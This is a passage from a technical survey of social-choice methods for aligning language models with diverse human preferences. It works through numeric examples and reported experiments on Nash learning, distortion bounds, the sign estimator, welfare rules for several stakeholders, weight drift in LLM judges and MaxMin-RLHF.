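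This protection depends on the regulariser. An entropy bonus treats every wording as a separate answer and pulls them all towards equal probability. With the bonus at the same strength, adding the paraphrase would cut B from 49.8% to about 33%, and an exact copy would have much the same effect. A penalty based on the reference policy avoids this only if that policy divides an answer's probability among its paraphrases without increasing the total. The regulariser can also favour particular options. Ma and colleagues, who use such games to choose between AI models for a given prompt, suggest a term for the cost of running each model. This is useful but violates neutrality, because a cheaper model gets more probability than its votes alone would give it.

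In regularised Nash training, Condorcet consistency depends on the penalty's strength. For the five voters, regularised RLHF makes red more likely than blue at every β above zero, if both start out equally likely. Regularised Nash training with τ = 0.1 instead gives blue 64%, red 31% and green 5%, which matches the majority's order. But red is more likely than blue whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the policy's own output, a condition similar to the one in the sampling example. With equal starting probabilities, this happens once τ exceeds about 0.43. When the penalty is very strong, the policy hardly moves from the reference, so training scores answers against nearly the same mixture as the Borda count does.

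A policy trained with this kind of penalty gives some probability to every answer the reference policy might give, so Pareto efficiency has to be restated. Green, for example, keeps a 5% probability even though everyone prefers red. The natural substitute requires that if everyone prefers a to b, training multiplies a's probability by a larger factor than b's. Regularised Nash training satisfies this because a is then more likely than b to beat an answer drawn from the policy.

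### Objections to lotteries

A lottery gives different answers to people who ask the same question. That may be acceptable for a favourite colour, but it is harder to accept for medical advice, where a patient who asks twice could get conflicting recommendations. In a cycle, a majority would also have preferred a specific alternative to whichever answer the lottery draws. If it draws A, 80% of people would rather have had C. A fixed answer has the same problem, and the same majority loses out every time. The argument for the lottery is therefore that it is fairer between groups over many uses, which is a weaker argument for someone who asks only once.

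The opposite complaint is that maximal lotteries often do not mix. With two answers and a 51% majority, the unregularised Nash policy always gives the majority's answer, as reward maximisation does. The lottery mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner, however large the minority, although Liu and colleagues describe Nash training as a way to preserve minority preferences. Two of the five voters rank blue last, yet the maximal lottery always picks blue. How well minorities fare therefore depends on how often real prompts lack a Condorcet winner, and the random-ranking theorems do not establish that frequency.

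Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. Their example has three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, while RLHF without a penalty always gives the first answer. Making the first type slightly more common than the other two switches RLHF entirely to the second answer but barely changes the Nash policy. This smoothness holds inside a cycle, but when there are only two answers, the Nash policy jumps from never giving an answer to always giving it as support crosses 50%.

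The penalty makes that jump more gradual. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a 51% majority gets its answer 52.5% of the time, and a 60% majority gets its answer 73% of the time. How much the penalty protects a minority depends on the reference policy, and the protection is small if the reference policy almost never gives the minority's preferred answer.

The proportional rule of Kim and colleagues addresses the complaint. In the cycle, it gives A 20%, B 40% and C 40%, which are their shares of first choices. It also satisfies monotonicity, so demoting an answer cannot make it more likely, whereas demoting C did so under the maximal lottery. However, with two answers and a 51% majority, the rule gives the less popular answer 49% of the time.

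## Preference strength and the welfare that comparisons miss

Majority, proportional and Nash rules all work from the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1, and 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 while the other 40% prefer B to A by 0.9. If people always pick the answer they like better, A gets 60% of the labels. But B's average utility is 0.3 higher, because 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 is 0.06. If the 60% preferred A by 0.9 and the 40% preferred B by 0.1, the labels would be identical, but A's average utility would be 0.5 higher.

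Inconsistent choices can reveal some of what is missing. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and picks x over y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where u is that person's utility. The parameter η measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more, so a higher η means less noise. With η = 10, the people who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A's share of the labels falls to 44% and B wins. A regains its majority only when η exceeds about 16.

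### Why vote shares do not determine total utility

If each person's chance of picking an answer rose linearly with its utility advantage, the average of everyone's chances would reveal the average advantage. The logistic curve flattens as the advantage grows, so a person who cares enormously is hardly more likely to pick their favourite than one who cares a lot. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any nonlinear link between advantage and chance, two populations can produce the same vote shares but have different average utilities, even with one prompt and two answers.

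For example, let η be 10. About 4.8% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.01. The small group almost always picks A and the large group picks B 52.5% of the time, so the labels split evenly. Yet A's average utility is 0.048 and B's is 0.0095. If we swap everyone's utilities for A and B, the labels still split evenly, but B's average utility is now five times A's. A developer with one label per person cannot tell these two populations apart, however many people take part.

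With many independent answers from each person, a developer could solve the problem by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each one. This also requires everyone to have the same η. Otherwise, a careful annotator who answers consistently appears to have stronger preferences than a careless annotator with the same utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for maximising total utility comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, and it has three premises:

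- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, so a person ranks lotteries by the average of some numerical utility.
- The collective preference also follows expected utility theory.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the collective preference does too.

The collective utility u₀ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + c$$

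where the weights αᵢ are not negative and at least one is positive. These premises do not make the weights equal, and they even allow one person to have all the weight. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, add the premise that the collective preference treats people symmetrically, which leads to an unweighted sum. But choices between lotteries do not put different people's utilities on a common scale, and equal weights mean little without one.

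The theorem also assumes that everyone can compare every pair of lotteries. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop that assumption and give each person a set of plausible utility functions. A person reserves judgment when those functions disagree about which lottery is better, and a forced choice between two answers does not record this indecision. The ordinary Pareto condition does not apply when some people prefer one lottery and the rest reserve judgment. Kurata and Nakamura therefore require that if nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the collective preference must not rank it as at least as good either. They prove that, provided everyone agrees on the order of at least one pair of outcomes, this condition holds exactly when, for every choice of one plausible utility function per person, some weighted sum of the chosen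 functions is among the collective's own.

The best-known dispute about Harsanyi's theorem is whether the sum in it is a sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that it need not be, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Expected utility theory guarantees a number whose average predicts a person's choices under risk, but it does not guarantee that this number measures how well off the person is. Suppose two people are cautious, so that the utility representing their choices is the square root of their well-being. One option gives each of them a well-being of 0.25, and another gives one of them 0.64 and the other nothing. Adding up utilities favors the first option, 1 to 0.8, even though the second has more total well-being, 0.64 to 0.5.

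| | Total well-being | Total of the utilities in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.64 and 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

A planner who adds the square roots satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and picks the equal option, although a utilitarian who adds well-being would pick the other. Sen and Weymark therefore argue that the theorem shows how to represent a collective preference but does not establish utilitarianism. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take to get an outcome show how much it matters to them. If he is right, the utilities in the theorem are the ones to add.

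Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that in reward modelling, the utilities in the Bradley-Terry model come from how consistently people choose between definite answers, not from their choices between lotteries. Using Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding these utilities therefore requires the further assumption that consistency and attitudes to risk measure the same thing.

### Distortion

A developer who wants to maximize total utility can still ask how much of it a method might lose. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for people who follow individual Bradley-Terry models with a common η. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 4 means the method always achieves at least a quarter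 of the highest possible average utility. The results below assume unlimited labels.

The key quantity is

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to 1 when η is small and close to η/2 when η is large. It measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. As the utility gap grows from 0 to 1, the chance of picking the better answer starts to rise at a slope of s₀ = η/4, but its average slope over the whole range is only s₁ = σ(η) − ½. D is s₀ divided by s₁. Writing U for average utility, these slopes limit the share of people who prefer x to y:

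$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s_0\,U(x) - s_1\,U(y)$$

A Nash policy π wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when π faces π*, so U(π*) is at most D times U(π). The proof for reward training without a penalty needs such a bound twice, because the Borda count only measures how each answer does against the sampled answers. The distortion of this training is therefore at most D². Gölz and colleagues also prove that it is at least about η when η is large.

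| η | Picks the better answer when the gap is 0.1 | Picks the better answer when the gap is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for unpenalised reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

No method can guarantee a distortion below D with one comparison per person and many possible answers. The proof extends the even-split example. About 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.01. Every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, so the developer can only guess which answer is special. With many answers, the guess is almost always wrong, and the policy gets about a fifth of the achievable utility.

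These bounds do not depend on the number of answers. In the older theory, where people always pick the answer they prefer, the distortion of even the best lottery rule grows with the number of answers, and the Borda count has infinite distortion. Noise makes the finite bounds possible, because people with weak preferences contradict one another more often.

The guarantee for Nash learning survives a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, if the comparison is with the best policy within the same limit. Standard reward training can do far worse under such a limit. An example with η = 10, based on Gölz and colleagues' construction, shows why:

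| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both a and b lose almost every comparison with c, but b wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, versus 0.022% for a). If c makes up 99.995% of the sampled answers, those comparisons determine the rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and the limit keeps c rare, the trained policy must choose between a and b. It favours b, even though a has about 500 times b's average utility and would win 73% of direct comparisons between them. In constructions like this, the distortion grows exponentially with η.

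The example depends on an answer that dominates the training data but the starting model hardly ever writes. Developers can avoid this mismatch by sampling the training answers from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines the mismatch and the effect of clipping rewards to a fixed range. Its subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", is more favorable to RLHF.

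### What a worst case means for a developer

A bound on distortion is useful when a developer knows nothing about the population, and it gives a reason to prefer Nash learning to reward training. It does not predict the loss for a particular group of users. To predict that, a developer would also need to know η, which cannot be inferred from one label per person. A 73% vote share could come from people who all slightly prefer the same answer and choose noisily, or from a population in which 73% strongly prefer it.

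The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose we halve everyone's utilities in the population with the special answer, add 0.5, and double η to 20. Every choice probability stays the same, so the people and the data are unchanged. The special answer now has an average utility of 0.524 and the others 0.505, so choosing another answer gives a ratio of 1.04 instead of 5, even though the worst-case bound has risen from 5 to 10. A large distortion therefore matters most when zero utility marks something important, such as a completely useless answer.

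Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and measured utility with held-out ratings. For Nash learning, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, which means the best fixed lottery for that group would have given it 28% more utility.

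Their own method reduced this figure to 1.08 by giving different lotteries to people in different groups. Given enough data, it guarantees a distortion of at most D for every listed group, even if the groups overlap. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The method needs to know each user's groups during both training and use, and this knowledge cannot improve the worst case if the groups are unrelated to preferences.

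### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues instead assume more about the population. They first show that, in a linear model where the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, ordinary reward training fits weights that point in the direction of an average of everyone's weights. People whose choices are more predictable count for less in this average, so training discounts people with strong preferences, who choose more predictably.

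Suppose half the population has weights (2, −1) on two features and the other half has (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), which is neutral about the second feature. But each person in the first half has about 0.68 times as much influence on the fitted reward as a person in the second half. The fitted reward therefore gives the second feature a positive weight, 0.23 times as large as the first feature's.

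The sign estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a count of the labels that the rewards mispredict, so a confident mistake counts the same as a narrow one. To make training possible, Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation of this count and sharpen it as training proceeds. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the approximation is the Soft Kemeny loss with τ = 1/λ, where λ is the sharpness. The sign estimator, which was designed to recover average utility, therefore uses essentially the same loss that An and colleagues designed to reproduce a voting rule.

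Majority preference agrees with average utility if the population is symmetric, meaning that for everyone whose utilities differ from the average in one direction, someone else's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. When two answers have equal average utility, such a population splits evenly between them, and raising one answer's average gives it a majority. Majority preferences therefore contain no cycles, and minimising the number of wrong labels recovers the utilitarian ranking. The mixed logit model with normally distributed tastes, which economists commonly use for varied consumers, satisfies this assumption.

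Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail in the same way as ordinary training. In one of the paper's examples, most people mildly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefer the other. Suppose 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10, with η = 1 and no upper limit on utilities. B is better by 2.3 on average, but A gets 51% of the labels. Both methods rank A first because it has the majority.

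To measure the gains, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 personas based on real people's survey answers. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility vector to each persona and treated the average of these vectors as the truth.

| | Ordinary training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
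| Angle between the fitted and true vectors | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the variance between personas scaled up 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method has some tolerance for violations. It also outperformed an algorithm that sorted users into two, three or five types, even though that algorithm knew which labels came from the same user. But a language model supplied all the preferences, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about human annotators. The true vectors also came from the same kind of linear model that the estimator fits. The theoretical error shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

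### Asking for more than one comparison

Some goals depend on how utility is distributed as well as on its average. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian rule, such as one that multiplies utilities, favours the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is not enough to apply such a rule, because the labels split evenly both when everyone is indifferent between two answers and when half the people strongly prefer each one.

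A second comparison from the same person shows which preferences go together. Suppose that on each of two prompts, half the people prefer the first answer. If it is the same half both times, a policy that always gives the first answer disappoints the other half twice. If it is the opposite half the second time, everyone gets their preferred answer once. Collecting one label per person gives the same data in both cases, but collecting both labels from each person distinguishes them. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, for linear models under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types. A developer could then optimise any welfare function, including an egalitarian one.

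Paired labels also help find the special answer that no method could find from single comparisons. If each person compares the same answer with two others, and their two choices are independent given their utilities, the special answer wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time, compared with 25% for any other answer. This is because its supporters pick it every time, which produces more double wins than chance would.

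Collecting the second label is not enough if training ignores who gave it. The ordinary loss and Nash learning use only vote shares, which are still even. A Condorcet loser is an answer that loses every majority contest. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per person, the lower bound of D still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of answers. To use the extra information fully, a method must sometimes favour a Condorcet loser because a few people care about it so much.

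Asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal differences that pairwise labels miss. Two populations can each be tied on every pairwise comparison and still have different favourites, such as red and blue in one and green and blue in the other. Pairwise labels therefore could not support exactly proportional answers, but best-of-three choices distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that such choices make the distribution of utilities almost completely identifiable in one model, again under structural conditions.

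Response times can indicate preference strength without any extra questions. In the example at the start, the 60% who barely prefer A might hesitate, while the 40% who strongly prefer B choose quickly. But people also take longer when the answers they are comparing are long, the subject is unfamiliar or they are interrupted, so a developer would have to account for these causes before using response times as weights.

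## Scoring answers for several named stakeholders

Some systems avoid pairwise labels by giving each answer a separate score for each stakeholder and then combining the scores. A travel assistant planning a trip for three friends might rate an itinerary by how well it serves each of them. These scores can record how strongly people feel, but the developer must choose a rule for combining them. Suppose three possible answers have these scores:

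| Answer | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | **1.80** | 0.072 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.70 | **0.180** | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.59 | 0.149 | **0.52** |

The sum picks X, the product picks Y and the minimum picks Z. Economists call these rules utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare. A fourth rule, lexicographic priority, puts the stakeholders in order, ranks answers by the first one's scores and uses the next one's only to break ties. It picks X if stakeholder 1 or 2 comes first and Z if stakeholder 3 does.

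The sum, product and minimum belong to one family, which *GTAlign* (2025) uses to combine the welfare of a user with that of the language model. For n stakeholders with scores u_i, and equal weights, it is

$$W_\rho = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ is 1, this is the average, which ranks answers the same way as the sum. As ρ goes to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them the same way as the product. As ρ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. X wins when ρ is above about 0.77, Y wins when ρ is between about −20 and 0.77, and Z wins only when ρ is below about −20. The minimum is therefore a far more extreme rule than the product.

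### Axioms for the four rules

The entries below follow from the definitions. The last two columns show whether rescaling or shifting all of one stakeholder's scores can change the ranking.

| Rule | Pareto efficiency | Anonymity | Independence | Multiply one stakeholder's scores | Add a constant to one stakeholder's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes, with equal weights | Only if scores count | Can change | No change |
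| Product | Yes, if no score is negative | Yes | Only if scores count | No change | Can change |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | Only if scores count | Can change | Can change |
| Lexicographic priority | Yes | No | Yes | No change | No change |

The sum, product and minimum fail Arrow's independence condition because they use the sizes of the scores as well as each stakeholder's order. These three rules and lexicographic priority all satisfy a weaker condition, under which the order of two answers X and Y can depend only on their scores, so removing a third answer Z never changes it. Lexicographic priority also satisfies Arrow's condition, but it makes the top-priority stakeholder a dictator in Arrow's sense.

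Pareto efficiency here covers only cases where every stakeholder prefers the same answer. The minimum may not change when an improvement helps some stakeholders and harms none. If Z's scores for stakeholders 1 and 3 rose to 0.9, its minimum would still be 0.52. Leximin, a refinement of the minimum rule, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Similarly, if one stakeholder's score is zero, the product stays at zero however much the others gain. *GTAlign* requires welfare to rise whenever one side gains and the other does not lose, but it measures welfare by the square root of the product, which does not rise if one side's score stays at zero.

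### Scales and zero points

Doubling stakeholder 3's scores changes the sums to 1.90 for X, 2.20 for Y and 2.14 for Z, so Y now has the highest sum. Y also replaces Z as the answer with the highest minimum score. Every product doubles, so Y still has the highest product.

*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), which studies how to assign options to people under uncertainty, gives scale invariance as a reason to use the product of utilities. It defines scale invariance as keeping the same ranking when all utilities are multiplied by the same constant, which is also true of the sum and the minimum. The product's advantage over them is that its ranking stays the same even when each stakeholder's utilities are multiplied by a different positive constant.

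The product's weakness is that its ranking depends on where each stakeholder's scale puts zero. If stakeholder 3's scores all rise by 1, as they would if someone replaced a scale starting at 0 with one starting at 1, the products become 0.792, 0.540 and 0.419, and X wins. The ranking by sum doesn't change, because every answer gains the same amount. A developer who uses the product therefore needs to decide what a score of zero means for each stakeholder.

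Scale also matters in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt and encourages those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when the reward combines several components, training favours those with higher variance and can ignore the rest. It proposes rescaling the components to equal variance within each group before combining them. The paper's components are objectives for one task, but the same arithmetic applies when each component is a stakeholder's score.

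Normalising each stakeholder's scores to the same variance means that doubling stakeholder 3's scale has no effect, but it also discards some of the information about how strongly each stakeholder prefers an answer. With only two answers, everyone's preference becomes equally strong, and the sum becomes a majority vote. The variance also depends on which answers GRPO happened to sample, so the order of X and Y can depend on whether Z is in the group.

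### The ranking hidden in the weights

Developers often use a weighted sum. Let stakeholder 3 have weight w and let the other two share the remaining 1 − w equally. The totals are

$$X = 0.85 - 0.75w, \qquad Y = 0.60 - 0.10w, \qquad Z = 0.52 + 0.03w$$

X beats Y only while w is below 5/13 (about 0.385), the weight at which stakeholder 3 counts 1.25 times as much as each of the others. Y then wins until w reaches 8/13 (about 0.615), and Z wins above that.

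The choice between a weight of 0.38 and 0.39 for stakeholder 3 determines whether the system accepts a very bad result for that stakeholder to please the other two. The stated weights can also hide how much each stakeholder influences the ranking, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Doubling stakeholder 3's scores under equal weights has the same effect as setting w to 1/2 on the original scale. A developer could therefore truthfully report equal weights while giving one stakeholder half of the total influence.

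### When a judge chooses the weights

In many systems, a language model judge gives each answer one overall score, and nobody states how much weight each stakeholder gets. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, argue that this score combines an estimate of how well the answer serves each person with a decision about how much each person counts. The judge's implicit weights can then change from one evaluation to the next.

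They take the ideal reward to be a weighted sum, Σw_i u_i, citing Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the choice of weights open. Here u_i is stakeholder i's true satisfaction and w_i is the intended weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The judge's score is

$$\hat R = \sum_i (w_i+\eta_i)(u_i+\delta_i) + \varepsilon$$

where δ_i is the error in judging satisfaction, η_i is the drift in the weight and ε is any remaining noise. If all the errors average zero, the three kinds of error are independent of one another and the errors δ_i are independent across stakeholders, the variance of the score splits into four parts:

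$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i)}_{\text{misjudged satisfaction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big)}_{\text{drifting weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\eta_i)\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i)}_{\text{interaction}} + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The weights always sum to 1, so drift can only move weight from one stakeholder to another. This changes an answer's score more when the stakeholders differ more in their satisfaction with it, and not at all when they are equally satisfied. Moving 0.05 of the weight from stakeholder 1 to stakeholder 3 lowers X's score by 0.04 and Y's by only 0.005. If the weights start equal, this is just enough to put Y ahead of X.

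When every weight drifts by the same typical amount and every pair of weights has the same covariance, the second part becomes

$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_i(u_i)$$

where σ_η² is the variance of each weight and Var_i(u_i) is the variance of satisfaction across stakeholders. That last quantity is about 0.127 for X and 0.002 for Y, so the same drift gives X's score 57 times as much variance.

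Zheng and colleagues derive a limit in which GRPO's decision to encourage or discourage an answer approaches a coin flip as the number of stakeholders, n, grows. Ordinary weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, rule out this limit. It requires σ_η² to stay the same size as n grows, but with ordinary weights σ_η² cannot exceed 1/n. The whole expression is therefore at most n/(n − 1) times the variance of satisfaction, even though its factor n²/(n − 1) grows with n. Drift can still do damage when stakeholders are far apart.

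### The travel-plan experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on five real travel queries, each adapted for two, three, five and eight travellers. For each query and group size, they wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan, 60 in total. They then produced 55 versions of each plan that changed the order, wording or formatting but kept the itinerary and its effects on each traveller. A consistent judge should give all versions of a plan the same score. The judges scored the plans from 1 to 10, with settings that minimise randomness.

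For one plan for three travellers, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

For the medium and good plans, the average variance across versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. The three judges' variance on exact repeats also roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.42. Rewording therefore added about the same proportion of variance with eight travellers as with two, so the growth does not come from rewording alone. On medium plans, Gemini's variance rose more than sixfold, while Qwen's fell slightly.

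The next experiment compared several ways of scoring. It used only the medium and good plans, and only Gemini, which gave identical scores to identical inputs. The numbers are variances across versions, so lower numbers mean more consistent scores.

| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Fixed rubric of quality criteria | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
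| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Score per traveller, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| The same traveller scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The same traveller scores, weights fixed in advance | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The rubric is fairly stable, but its criteria, such as timing and credibility, apply to the whole plan. So a judge who scores "constraint satisfaction" for eight people must still decide whose constraints matter most.

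To isolate weight drift, Zheng and colleagues held each version's traveller scores fixed and calculated how much the total changed when the judge's weights differed from their average across versions. They reported this change as a percentage of the typical standard deviation of scores within a group of versions.

| Travellers | Average shift | Shift at the 95th percentile | Range of shifts | Share of score variance due to drift |
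|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 51.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 61.4% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 81.2% | 5.3% |

Drift therefore explains only 2% to 7% of the variance, though it occasionally moves a score far enough to reverse the order of two answers with close scores. Misjudged satisfaction is the larger problem on average. With eight travellers, replacing the judge's weights with equal ones lowered the variance by a quarter, from 0.96 to 0.72. Drift accounts for only about 5% of the variance, so most of this improvement must have another cause. Unequal weights probably add variance even if they never drift, because they rely more heavily on a few noisy scores.

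In one of the worst cases, Gemini gave five travellers satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. For one version of the plan, it weighted the two unhappy travellers more heavily than usual, which lowered the total from about 4.4 to 3.7. But this was one of the good plans, which were supposed to meet everyone's firm requirements and treat travellers evenly, so the scores of 1 and 2 suggest that Gemini had also misjudged those travellers' satisfaction.

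### Separating estimation from aggregation

The proposed remedy, DECOMPR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any answer. In principle, a traveller should get more weight if joining the group costs them more compared with travelling alone. Calculating that loss would require planning every trip separately, so DECOMPR uses the difficulty of each person's demands as a substitute. A program counts hard constraints, soft preferences and conflicts with other travellers, with fixed values for each, to produce a difficulty score d_i. The weights are

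$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small τ concentrates them on the traveller who is hardest to satisfy. For example, with τ = 2, difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the travellers' satisfaction scores are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, the plan scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights.

DECOMPR then evaluates each traveller separately. It relies first on facts that software tools can verify and on automatic constraint checks, and uses a language model for softer preferences. A subjective checklist can make up at most 20% of each traveller's score.

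Fixing the weights removes drift by construction, but the table shows a mixed effect on total variance. Compared with the judge's own weights, weights fixed at τ = 5 gave lower variance for three and eight travellers, about the same for five and slightly higher for two. Asking the judge many times and averaging the results would also remove random drift, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, the result would still follow the judge's average weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants.

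They also used DECOMPR as the reward for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 6,000 travel queries. On 650 new tasks, the results were:

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DECOMPR was the only reward that improved both fairness and utility over the untrained policy. Its fairness advantage over the single overall score grew from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, as Zheng and colleagues predicted. But its utility advantage shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%, although they describe the overall advantage as increasing with difficulty.

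The training experiment also changed two things at once, since DECOMPR had both fixed weights and better-verified satisfaction scores. No comparison used those scores with equal weights or with weights chosen by a judge. Given how little variance came from drift, the better scores may account for much of the gain. All the experiments concern travel planning, where software can check prices and opening hours. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks would depend more on a language model's estimates.

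### Max-min reward training

Before this work on judges, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had built the minimum rule into policy training. Their method sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels and refitting the models. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of the group with the lowest average, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy:

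$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the worst-off group under the current policy and updates the policy in that group's favour.

If we treat the three stakeholders as groups and ignore the penalty, the best policy gives Y with probability 3/13 and Z with probability 10/13. Everyone's average score is then about 0.538, which is better for the worst-off stakeholder than always giving Z. This mixture also maximizes a weighted sum with weight 8/13 on stakeholder 3, though that sum rates Y and Z equally. Max-min training therefore has implicit weights too, and they depend on the scores of the available answers.

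In their main experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. When two groups were equally common, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this accuracy fell to 42%. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, the single-reward policy trained on a ten-to-one split won 45% to 46% of these comparisons by the smaller group's standards, while the max-min policy won 56% to 60%. Each win rate has a standard error of about seven points because the tests used only 50 prompts.

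Chakraborty and colleagues also prove an "impossibility result", a lower bound on the gap between a single-reward policy and the best policy for a particular group. Max-min training also produces one policy for everyone, so it cannot give every group its ideal policy when those ideals differ. Its advantage is that it limits the shortfall of the worst-off group by maximizing the lowest reward any group receives.

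A more basic difficulty is that preference labels cannot determine which group is worst off. They determine only the differences between a group's rewards, so adding 1 to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. But that shift can change which group has the lowest reward, and therefore which answer the minimum rule selects. A developer could measure each group's gains from its average reward under the reference policy, but this treats the reference policy as a fair starting point. The groups' scales also need to be comparable, and as the discussion of preference strength showed, a group may appear to care more simply because its members choose more consistently.

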